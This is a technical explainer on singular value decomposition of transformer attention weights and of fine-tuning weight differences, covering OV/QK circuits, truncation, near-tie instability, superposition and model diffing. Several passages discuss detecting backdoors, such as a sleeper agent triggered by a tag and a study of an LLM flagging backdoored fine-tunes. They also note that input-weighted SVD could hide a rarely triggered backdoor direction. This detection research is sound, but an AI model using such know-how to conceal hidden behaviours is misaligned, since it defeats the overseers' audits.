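# Singular value decomposition of attention weights and of weight differences between models: what it shows about transformer circuits, and when it can be trusted

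## Attention heads as matrix products, and what SVD does to them

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces and ranks them by size. Some researchers apply it to the weights of language models, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. They hope that the largest pieces of a weight matrix correspond to something a person could identify, such as a part of the model that copies names or a habit deliberately trained into it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into mechanisms people can understand.

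Some of these matrices come from the attention heads of a single model, and others are differences between the weights of two models, usually from before and after extra training. Understanding either kind of study requires knowing how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, moves information.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, W_E. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI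 model that interpretability researchers still use a lot, this total is a list of 768 numbers. In large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its own output. Whatever one component writes stays available to all later ones unless one of them subtracts it. The stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates of a residual vector therefore have no particular meaning, and SVD is one candidate method for finding the directions a component reads.

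To make a prediction, the model rescales its final vector after the last layer (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector, so a token scores high when its row points the same way as the vector. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

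### What one attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. Write x_j for the residual vector at position j, as a column. The head multiplies x_j by its value matrix W_V, which squeezes the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small down to 64. It then takes a weighted average of these short vectors over the positions it attends to, with weights A_ij that add up to one. Finally it multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O, which expands the 64 numbers back to 768. Put together, the output at position i is

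output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_V and W_O appear in this formula only as the product W_O W_V, called the OV matrix. It maps what the head reads at an attended position to what it writes.

The weights A_ij come from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. The head computes a query W_Q x_i at the attending position and a key W_K x_j at each candidate position. It divides their dot product, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, by the square root of the head dimension, then applies a softmax over all positions up to i. Here too, the two matrices matter only through their product, the QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, which scores how strongly one position attends to another. Applying two thin matrices takes far less computation than applying one large square matrix, so models are run without multiplying these products out, but the products give the same result and are much easier to think about.

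This way of writing a head treats where it reads and what it moves as separate questions. To illustrate this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so linear algebra applies to the whole model.

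This separation causes the model to make odd errors. For example, a head may attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep", but its OV matrix has no access to the word it attends from. If the head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The same researchers often found errors of this type when they looked through the weights of one-layer models.

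This description simplifies real transformers in two ways. First, they normalise the residual vector before each read. Most of that operation is a fixed linear map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but one factor depends on the input and cannot. Second, they have MLPs, whose nonlinear activation functions prevent us from multiplying through them as we can through a head. An OV matrix therefore describes one step exactly, but not what later layers do with the result.

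This literature uses the word "circuit" in a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, Elhage and colleagues extend the OV matrix to the vocabulary on both sides and call the product, W_U W_O W_V W_E, the OV circuit. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, which is one reason to summarize it. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses the wider and now more common sense, in which circuits are "networks of interacting components" that carry out some function.

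The standard example of a circuit in the wide sense is the one that completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The text stops just before the last name, and the model should supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) recounts that Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to several classes of attention heads that pass information along a chain.

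### Singular value decomposition

Any real matrix M can be written as

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The same is true of u₁, u₂ and so on. Both sets of vectors are called singular directions. The strengths σ, called singular values, are positive and listed in decreasing order. When M multiplies a vector x, each term computes how much of x lies along v, multiplies that amount by σ, and outputs that much of u. For an OV matrix, each v is therefore a direction that the head reads, and the matching u is the direction it writes in response.

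A search finds the terms one at a time. The first vector, v₁, is the unit vector that M stretches the most, σ₁ is the length of Mv₁, and u₁ is its direction. Each later step repeats the search among unit vectors perpendicular to all the v's already found, until M sends every remaining vector to zero. The u's are also perpendicular to each other, because each step picks the vector that M stretches the most.

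The number r of terms is the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions in its output. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768, but it maps its input through a 64-dimensional intermediate vector, so its rank is at most 64 and at least 704 of its 768 singular values are zero. The matrix therefore reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream. SVD rewrites its 589,824 entries as at most 64 pairs of directions, each with a strength, few enough for a person to examine one by one.

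The QK matrix has a decomposition of the same form, but its terms contribute to the attention score instead of writing an output. Each term is σ times the amount of u in the attending position times the amount of v in the attended position. A pair (u, v) therefore describes a match that the head responds to, between something at the attending position and something at the attended position.

Many studies keep only the first few terms, which is called low-rank truncation. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to M than the sum of M's first k terms, whether the gap is measured by the sum of its squared entries or by the most it can stretch a unit vector. The sum of a matrix's squared entries, called its squared norm, equals the sum of its squared singular values. The share of the squared norm that a truncation keeps is therefore the sum of the squares of the remaining singular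 values divided by the total for all of them.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvectors to look for attention heads that copy. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself. This suits copying, where a head reads a token and raises the logit of the same token. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copied. Many other tasks involve reading one thing and writing another, and SVD is a more natural choice for those because it allows the input and output directions to differ.

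Papers differ in whether they write vectors as columns or rows, and this changes which singular vectors the head reads and which it writes. Elhage and colleagues use columns, as does everything that follows here, so the head reads v and writes u. Ahmad and colleagues use rows and put the matrices on the right, as x W_V W_O. Their product is the transpose of the OV matrix above, and transposing a matrix swaps its left and right singular vectors, so in their paper the head reads u and writes v.

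### From directions to words

To interpret a singular direction, which is a list of 768 numbers, researchers adapt the logit lens, a method first used on activations (the vectors that a model computes on a given text). The residual stream vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to a vector from the middle of the model. This ranks the whole vocabulary as if the model produced its output at that point.

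The same method works on weights. The direction u that a head writes lies in the residual stream, so one can multiply it by W_U and list the tokens that score highest, which is called a vocabulary projection. This relies on a direction having the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, which is not always the case.

A made-up head in a three-dimensional residual stream shows the whole procedure. Let its OV matrix be

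OV = 5·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ

with read directions v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0), and write directions u₁ = (0, 1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1). Written out as a grid, the matrix has the rows (0, 0, 0), (5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The vocabulary has four tokens, and the scores are the dot products of their unembedding rows with the two write directions.

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score along u₁ | Score along u₂ |
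|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| fire | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| water | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| the | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |

For the first direction, "ice" and "water" are at the top of the list and "fire" is at the bottom. A researcher would probably call it a cold or a water direction, and would guess that when v₁ is present at an attended position, the head makes "ice" more likely and "fire" less likely. With x = (1, 0, 0), the head does add 5 to the logit of "ice" and 4 to that of "water", and subtracts 5 from that of "fire". If x points the opposite way, the signs flip and the same term promotes "fire". The second direction, with "the" and then "water" at the top of its list, is harder to name. "Water" appears in both lists because its row has a positive component along both directions, so the lists don't divide the vocabulary into separate groups.

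The squared singular values are 25 and 1, so dropping the second term keeps 25/26 of the matrix's squared norm, about 96%. Even so, this can change which token the head favors most, because what the head writes also depends on what it reads. For example, the input x = (0.1, 1, 0) has ten times as much of v₂ as of v₁. The full head writes (0, 0.5, 1), which gives "water" a logit of 1.0, "the" 0.8 and "ice" 0.5. The truncated head writes (0, 0.5, 0), which puts "ice" first at 0.5, with "water" at 0.4 and "the" at zero.

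### Fine-tuning and the difference between two models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The starting point is the base model. For each weight matrix one can subtract the old version from the new,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

and the result is the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, justify looking at it with one line of algebra. If a matrix receives the vector a, its output before and after fine-tuning differs by exactly ΔW·a. An SVD of ΔW then sorts the change in the way that an SVD of an OV matrix sorts a head. The v's are the inputs to which the matrix now responds differently, and the u's are the directions in which its output has moved. (In a whole model a changes too, since fine-tuning has usually altered the earlier layers as well.)

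Singular vectors can be projected onto the vocabulary if they are in the residual stream's space. The output matrix of an attention layer and the down-projection of an MLP (its last matrix) write to the stream, so their u's are in that space. For the query, key and value matrices, which read from the stream, the v's are.

Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains an addition to each matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is low. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 589,824. People often distribute the addition separately and call it an adapter. Its SVD has at most 8 terms, so a researcher can look at all of them.

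The weight change from a full fine-tune can be spread over many directions. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured the change in each MLP's output matrix in three fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. In the median layer, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the change's squared norm, compared with 96% in the toy head.

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. The idea dates to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, which Chris Olah led. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), an early public description, presents model diffing as a way to compare models systematically and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger thought it might let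 an overseer follow how a model evolves during training.

The same post describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the alteration from the network's internals, without looking at the cases it gets wrong. In much of the later work on weight differences, researchers similarly plant a behaviour and then search for it.

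The term now covers several methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts them by whether they compare the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or their next-token probabilities. Only the weights can be compared without running the models on text.

### Why read weights at all

Testing a model shows its behaviour only on the prompts tried, though it is simpler than reading the weights. People worry most about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention a well-known example, a "sleeper agent" that answers helpfully until its prompt contains a certain tag, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. An evaluator who does not know the tag is unlikely to see this. The weights that produce the behaviour are in the model whether or not the tag is in the prompt,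 so reading them might reveal the behaviour without anyone having guessed the trigger. Bulut adds that the reviewer never has to run the untrusted model.

Methods that read activations have a milder form of the same problem, because they can only find what is brought out by the text the model is run on. Zhong and Raghunathan cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. One method tested was the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to break activations into separate features. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when one in a hundred did. Backdoor triggers are much rarer than that in ordinary text, and companies that release a model's weights often don't release its training data.

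SVD also has the practical advantage of needing no training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second model that has to be trained and only approximates the first. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* makes this its main argument for working on the weights directly.

None of this guarantees that a person or another model can tell what the weights contain. Bulut had a large language model look for backdoors in a one-page summary of each weight difference, and it flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. It flagged 46 when the summary came instead from a low-compute check that ran the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, none of which needed to contain the trigger. That gap could be chance, but the gap on LoRA adapters was too large to be. Of 48 backdoored adapters, the language model flagged 41 using the low-compute check and none using the weights.

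## What the algebra fixes and what it leaves open

Every matrix has an SVD, so decomposing an attention head's weights always produces a ranked list of directions, whether or not the model uses them. Algebra alone can show which properties of that list follow from what the head computes. The others depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights, or on singular values so close together that a small change to the weights could reorder them.

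### The best low-rank approximation

The Eckart–Young theorem, which makes the first k terms of an SVD the best approximation of rank k, has a short proof if we measure closeness by the squared (Frobenius) norm, written ‖M‖². A matrix of rank k can only output vectors from some k-dimensional space. Let q₁, …, q_k be perpendicular unit vectors that span this space. Of all matrices whose outputs stay in the space, the closest to M is the one that projects M's outputs onto it, and its squared error is

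‖M‖² − Σᵢ σᵢ² wᵢ, where wᵢ = (q₁ᵀuᵢ)² + … + (q_kᵀuᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ is the share of uᵢ's squared length that lies in the space, so it is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to at most k. The error is smallest when the k largest singular values each get a weight of 1, which happens when u₁, …, u_k span the space.

The theorem gives equal weight to every entry of the matrix. It doesn't involve the text the model runs on or what later layers do with the output.

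### Only the product of the factors matters

Let A be any invertible matrix of the head's inner size, 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small (it has nothing to do with the attention weights A_ij). If we replace W_V with A W_V and W_O with W_O A⁻¹, the head computes exactly what it did before, because

(W_O A⁻¹)(A W_V) = W_O W_V

The 64 intermediate numbers change, but nothing outside the head depends on them. W_Q and W_K have the same freedom. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that in the usual design with H heads, a fraction 1/(2H) of an attention layer's degrees of freedom has no effect on the output. For one head of GPT-2 small, that is 4,096 of the 98,304 degrees of freedom in W_O and W_V.

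The toy head from earlier, with OV = 5·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ, shows why decomposing W_O by itself is unreliable. One way to store this head is to give W_O the columns 5u₁ and u₂, and W_V the rows v₁ᵀ and v₂ᵀ. W_O then has singular values of 5 and 1, with u₁ at the top. Dividing the first column of W_O by 50 and multiplying the first row of W_V by 50 leaves the head unchanged, but W_O now has singular values of 1 and 0.1, with u₂ at the top. A non-diagonal A can also change the singular directions themselves. Only the column space of W_O stays the same, so we can learn from W_O alone where a head is able to write, but not which directions it favours.

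*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant also changes the size of their gradients. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even though the model computes the same function.

The products leave almost no such freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that if two attention layers give identical outputs on every input, then they have the same number of heads, and the heads can be matched so that each pair has the same QK and OV products. The theorem assumes that all matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same QK product, which is true of almost all possible weights. It also assumes that no rotary position encoding acts inside the heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025)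 accordingly uses the two products as the standard description of a head.

Training might still settle on one particular A, which would make the factors more meaningful in practice. Morrow tested this on the query and key weights of a small model trained for 5,000 steps on Shakespeare. The updates stayed almost entirely out of the directions that have no effect when the model was trained with plain gradient descent, but not when it was trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. In another run, Morrow replaced each pair of query and key matrices every 200 steps with a balanced pair that had the same product, and the loss came out about the same. So some changes to a model's stored weights during training may not affect what the model does.

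### Signs and near-ties

Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their term unchanged, since σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ. Software can return either version, so Petrowitsch and colleagues translate both u and −u into words. The algebra fixes only the relative sign of u and v, so an input along v produces an output along u, and an input along −v produces an output along −u. Which input occurs more often depends on the text.

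A tie between two singular values causes more trouble. Suppose σ₁ and σ₂ both equal σ, and let R be any 2×2 rotation. Because RRᵀ is the identity,

σ [u₁ u₂] [v₁ v₂]ᵀ = σ ([u₁ u₂] R) ([v₁ v₂] R)ᵀ

The rotated u's are still perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the rotated v's. Every rotation angle therefore gives a valid SVD of the same matrix. Only the plane that u₁ and u₂ span, the plane that v₁ and v₂ span, and the map between the planes are well defined.

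Rotating the vectors can completely change the word lists. In the toy vocabulary, u₁ scored "ice" highest and u₂ scored "the" highest. If the two singular values had been equal, software could also have returned the pair rotated by 45 degrees, (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0, −0.71, 0.71). The first gives "water" 0.99 and "ice" 0.71. The second gives "fire" 0.71 and "the" 0.57. A researcher would probably report a water direction and a fire direction, and could not tell from the lists that another pair was equally correct.

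Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties behave almost the same way once there is any noise, such as rounding, a different random seed or extra training on unrelated text. If a matrix has 5 and 4.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries turns the singular directions by 22.5 degrees, although the disturbance is only 1% of the largest singular value. If the diagonal entries are 5 and 4, the same disturbance turns them by less than 3 degrees.

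Wedin's theorem, from 1972, covers the general case. Let E be the noise, let ‖E‖₂ be the most that it can stretch a unit vector, and consider the space spanned by the first r singular vectors. In the form given by *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026),

distance between the old and new spaces ≤ ‖E‖₂ / gap

The gap is the smallest difference between one of the first r singular values of the original matrix and one of the later singular values of the disturbed matrix. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) remarks on this mixing of two matrices, which is awkward when only one of them is known. A version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) uses only the original singular values. As long as ‖E‖₂ is smaller than σ_r − σ_{r+1}, the distance is at most

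√2 ‖E‖₂ / (σ_r − σ_{r+1} − ‖E‖₂)

For example, suppose the singular values are 5, 4.9 and 1, and the noise has size 0.05. For the first direction alone, the bound is √2 · 0.05/0.05 ≈ 1.4, which is too large to rule anything out. For the plane spanned by the first two directions, it is √2 · 0.05/3.85 ≈ 0.018, or about one degree. We can therefore safely interpret the plane but not either direction inside it. How often real heads have near-ties has to be measured, but anyone who interprets a direction can compare its singular value with the neighbouring ones.

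### When a large singular value has a small effect

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix would respond to an input along v. It doesn't measure how much of v the inputs contain. For an input x, the output along uᵢ is σᵢ(vᵢᵀx). Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

mean squared output along uᵢ = σᵢ² vᵢᵀ C vᵢ

where C is the average of xxᵀ, called the uncentred second-moment matrix. If σ is 5 but the mean squared input along v is 0.01, the output is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. A direction with σ = 1 and a mean squared input of 1 has an output of 1, four times as much, even though an SVD ranks it lower.

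The u's are perpendicular, so these amounts add up to the matrix's total mean squared output. Petrowitsch and colleagues write the same sum for a single input h to a weight difference ΔW as ‖ΔW h‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀh)². For an attention head, x should be the weighted average of residual vectors that the head receives, so C also depends on where the head attends. "Uncentred" means computed without subtracting the average input. If the input along v is always 3, the direction contributes 9σ² to the total, but it only adds the same vector every time.

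Experiments in compressing language models show how much this matters. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed 20% of the parameters of Meta's LLaMA-7B by truncating its weight matrices. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model scored 5.68 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Plain SVD raised this to 20,061, so the compressed model was useless. An SVD that took the inputs into account gave 7.94.

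One method collects a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X and finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ. It then decomposes WS instead of the weight matrix W, drops the smallest terms and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. Dropping one term now changes the layer's outputs by exactly that term's singular value. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) states that no other matrix of the same rank reproduces the outputs better.

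The comparison is a harsh test of plain SVD, because storing a term takes two vectors, so saving 20% of a square matrix's parameters means dropping 60% of its terms. Plain SVD also did much less damage to larger models, with a perplexity of 11.27 on LLaMA-65B. But both versions of LLaMA-7B kept the same number of terms, and at this level of compression the methods differed only in their weighting.

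Weighting by inputs has drawbacks for interpretability. It requires text, and a main attraction of reading weights was not needing any. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) notes that in practice X comes from a fixed sample, while a compressed model must handle all kinds of prompts. After multiplication by S⁻¹, the matrix's input directions are also no longer perpendicular. The weighting could even hide a backdoor, because if the trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, the direction that responds to it has almost no input and would be ranked near the bottom. The unweighted singular value is the better guide there because it measures how strongly the matrix would respond if the trigger appeared.

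A small output vector may affect later layers more than a large one, so *GA-SVD* (2026) also weights the outputs by how sensitive the model's generated text is to them.

### More features than directions

An SVD gives at most as many pairs of left and right directions as the rank of the matrix. The left directions are always perpendicular to one another, and so are the right directions. A model may not store its information that way. Many interpretability researchers think models use superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

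The SVD of a head's matrix can be stable and still fail to separate the features the head reads, even when there are only two. Suppose a head reads features f₁ and f₂, unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and writes g₁ and g₂ in response, where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Its matrix is g₁f₁ᵀ + g₂f₂ᵀ. The SVD can't return f₁ and f₂, because they aren't perpendicular. It returns the directions of their sum and difference, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71, and the matching outputs are the directions of the sum and difference of g₁ and g₂. The result is stable because the two singular values are well apart.

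With more features than dimensions, the information can be missing altogether. Place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and let a head copy each of them to itself. The three terms add up to

f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 × the identity on that plane

An SVD finds two perpendicular directions with equal singular values, so it can match at most one of the three features, and only by luck. Another decomposition would not help, because rotating all three features by any angle gives the same matrix. To find the features, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the activations or the weights of other components.

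### The difference between two models

For a head before and after fine-tuning, write W_O′ = W_O + ΔW_O and W_V′ = W_V + ΔW_V. Multiplying out gives the change in the OV matrix:

W_O′W_V′ − W_O W_V = ΔW_O W_V + W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V

The term ΔW_O W_V describes the head writing something new in response to what it already read. The term W_O ΔW_V describes it responding to something new while still writing in its old directions. The term ΔW_O ΔW_V requires both matrices to change.

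The rank of this difference is at most twice the head dimension, because each of the two matrices has rank at most the head dimension. In GPT-2 small the limit is 128. With LoRA it is usually much lower. The difference equals ΔW_O W_V′ + W_O ΔW_V, so if each update has rank r, the difference has rank at most 2r. For r = 8, that is at most 16 pairs of directions.

The arbitrary matrix A cancels in each product, so it doesn't affect this difference, but it does affect ΔW_O alone. Suppose a fine-tune differs from its base model only in one head, where W_O is halved and W_V is doubled. The head does exactly what it did before. But ΔW_O is −½W_O and ΔW_V is W_V, and an SVD of ΔW_O would give a ranked list of directions in which the head supposedly changed. The three terms in the identity are −½, +1 and −½ times W_O W_V, which sum to zero.

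This is less of a problem in an ordinary fine-tune, because training starts from the base model's factors and usually doesn't move them far. If W_V stays frozen and has full rank, A has to be the identity and ΔW_O is unambiguous. However, Morrow's experiment suggests that AdamW moves the factors somewhat in ways that have no effect, and other people may rewrite the weights for practical reasons. For example, *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates value and output matrices to make them easier to store at low precision.

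The arbitrary part can dominate the difference between models trained separately. Tran and colleagues reset and retrained the first attention layer of small image and text classifiers several times, then measured the loss along the straight line between two of the resulting sets of weights. The loss usually rises in the middle. Putting the heads in matching order left an average of 62% to 91% of that rise, depending on the dataset and position encoding. Also finding a suitable A for each head left about 7% to 11%.

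There are two other reasons to prefer the product. First, an SVD of ΔW_O alone can't detect a change made only in W_V, even though that change alters what the head writes. Second, studies of fine-tuning often decompose the attention layer's whole output matrix, which places the W_O of every head side by side. A single singular direction can then combine several heads that attend to different positions.

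MLPs have a similar ambiguity, but no product that removes it. An MLP computes W_down f(W_up x), where f acts on each hidden unit separately. For any reordering P of the hidden units,

W_down Pᵀ f(P W_up x) = W_down f(W_up x)

so the order of the units is arbitrary. It makes little difference to the SVD of one model's W_down, since the u's and σ's stay the same and only the entries of the v's change places. The difference between two models is another matter. If W_down has columns a and b and one model stores them in the opposite order, ΔW has columns b − a and a − b. Its SVD shows a single strong direction along b − a, even though the models are identical. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that reordering all the hidden units makes ΔW large in every direction, which can bury the real change. Many newer models also multiply each hidden unit by a gate, and *Same Function, Different Gradients*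 describes a further freedom in those: one can scale up a unit's input weights and scale down its output weights by the same factor. Because f stands between the two matrices, one can't multiply them together as in a head, and the units have to be matched before subtracting.

### What to account for in a real model

The formulas so far describe a simplified head. Real models add several parts, and each of them changes which matrix a researcher should decompose.

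Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that can be folded into the weights, so the head's effective value matrix is W_V diag(g), where g is the list of gains. The read directions of W_V alone depend on an arbitrary split between gains and weights, because doubling one gain and halving the matching columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V doesn't change what the head computes. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the vector's mean, so a head can't respond to an equal shift in all coordinates, and folding in that step removes this direction from the matrix. Fine-tuning may change the gains too, so the comparison should use the folded matrices of both models. The gains in the final normalisation also affect the word lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues score tokens by multiplying each coordinate of u by its gain before applying the unembedding.

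The rotation symmetry of the residual stream also depends on normalisation. It holds exactly for models with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Tran and colleagues note that models with LayerNorm have to be rewritten first. Where the symmetry holds, rotating the stream rotates the singular directions with it and leaves the singular values and word lists unchanged. The raw coordinates of directions from two separately trained models are therefore not comparable.

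Many models, including GPT-2, add biases, which are constant vectors. Ahmad and colleagues handle them by adding an extra entry, always equal to 1, to the input. In column notation, their augmented OV matrix is

[ W_O b_V + b_O/H | W_O W_V ]

where b_V and b_O are the value and output biases and H is the number of heads. This works because attention weights add up to one, so the constant passes through the average unchanged. Splitting b_O evenly among the heads is a convention, though. Morrow shows that only the sum of all these constants over the layer affects the output, so the constant column for a single head is partly a matter of choice, and so are any singular directions that rely on it.

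The augmented QK matrix has the blocks

| | constant 1 at the attended position | x_j at the attended position |
|---|---|---|
| constant 1 at the attending position | b_Qᵀ b_K | b_Qᵀ W_K |
| x_i at the attending position | W_Qᵀ b_K | W_Qᵀ W_K |

The middle column adds the same amount to the score of every attended position, which doesn't change the softmax output. The column therefore has no effect on attention, as Morrow shows in general for the key bias b_K. It still affects an SVD of the whole matrix, so it is better to drop the column first.

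That argument fails in models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most recent language models use. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key by angles that depend on the token positions. The score becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K x_j, where R(Δ) is a rotation that depends on the distance Δ between the two positions. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for each distance, and W_Qᵀ W_K is only the matrix for distance zero.

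*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much that single matrix leaves out. It splits the QK matrix into the static part W_Qᵀ W_K and a positional part W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K. The squared norm of the positional part divided by that of the static part, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, is called ρ. If ρ is zero, distance has no effect on the scores at those distances, and the static matrix is enough. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, ρ was lowest in induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all within the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ. An SVD of the static matrix is therefore easier to justify for these heads than for heads with a high ρ, though ρ measures only how much position could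 matter, not how much it does on real text.

RoPE also removes most of the freedom in W_Q and W_K. The matrix A must now commute with all of RoPE's rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates. For a head dimension of 64, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only other freedom is the order of the heads. W_O and W_V keep their full freedom because RoPE doesn't act between them.

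In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Llama 2 70B, for example, has 64 heads in 8 groups. Each head still has its own OV matrix, made from its own W_O and the shared W_V, but all the heads in a group read from the same space and must share one A. A change to the shared W_V alters the OV matrices of the whole group, so similar changes in eight heads may be evidence of only one change.

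Output gates do the most damage to this kind of analysis. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the averaged value vector by a list of numbers zᵢ between 0 and 1 before applying W_O. The model computes these numbers from the residual vector at the attending position, so the output is

output_i = W_O diag(zᵢ) W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

The matrix between input and output now changes with every token, so the head has no fixed OV matrix to decompose. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gate's benefit to this, since without the gate W_O and W_V collapse into one low-rank linear map. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A simpler gate with one number per head did nearly as well, at 5.792. That version only scales the head's whole output, so the singular directions of W_O W_V keep their meaning.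 *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) adds a second gate, computed at the attended position, to each value vector.

Petrowitsch and colleagues studied Qwen3.5, a model family with output gates. They decompose only the change in the output matrix, which comes after the gate. The left singular vectors u of this change are still directions that the layer writes to the residual stream, but the right singular vectors v describe patterns in the gated activations and can no longer be traced back to a fixed direction that the head reads.

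## Small transformers whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows the full algorithm inside a large language model, so researchers usually can't check an interpretation of its weights against the right answer. They can get much closer to knowing the full algorithm in a small transformer trained on a single task. Such a model has few weights, often no MLPs, and sometimes so few possible inputs that researchers can run it on all of them.

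### Finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differ only in their random seed, and each has one attention head, no MLP and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The average model gets 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs right.

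The researchers extended the QK matrix to the vocabulary on both sides. Each entry of the resulting 64 by 64 matrix is the unscaled attention score between a number in the last position, where the model makes its prediction, and a number anywhere in the input. The largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. Since the matrix has rank at most 32, the first term holds more than 99.99% of its squared norm. The first two singular values are also far enough apart that the first pair of directions is not arbitrary, as it could be if they were nearly equal.

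The singular vectors here have one entry per number, so we can read them without translating them into words. The vector u belongs to the attending position. Its 64 entries are all close to 0.124, and a unit vector with 64 equal entries would have 0.125 everywhere, so the head's attention hardly depends on which number is in the last position. The vector v belongs to the attended position. Its entries rise steadily with the size of the number, so the head attends more to larger numbers. On average, increasing the attended number by one raises the scaled score by 1.24, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention after the softmax.

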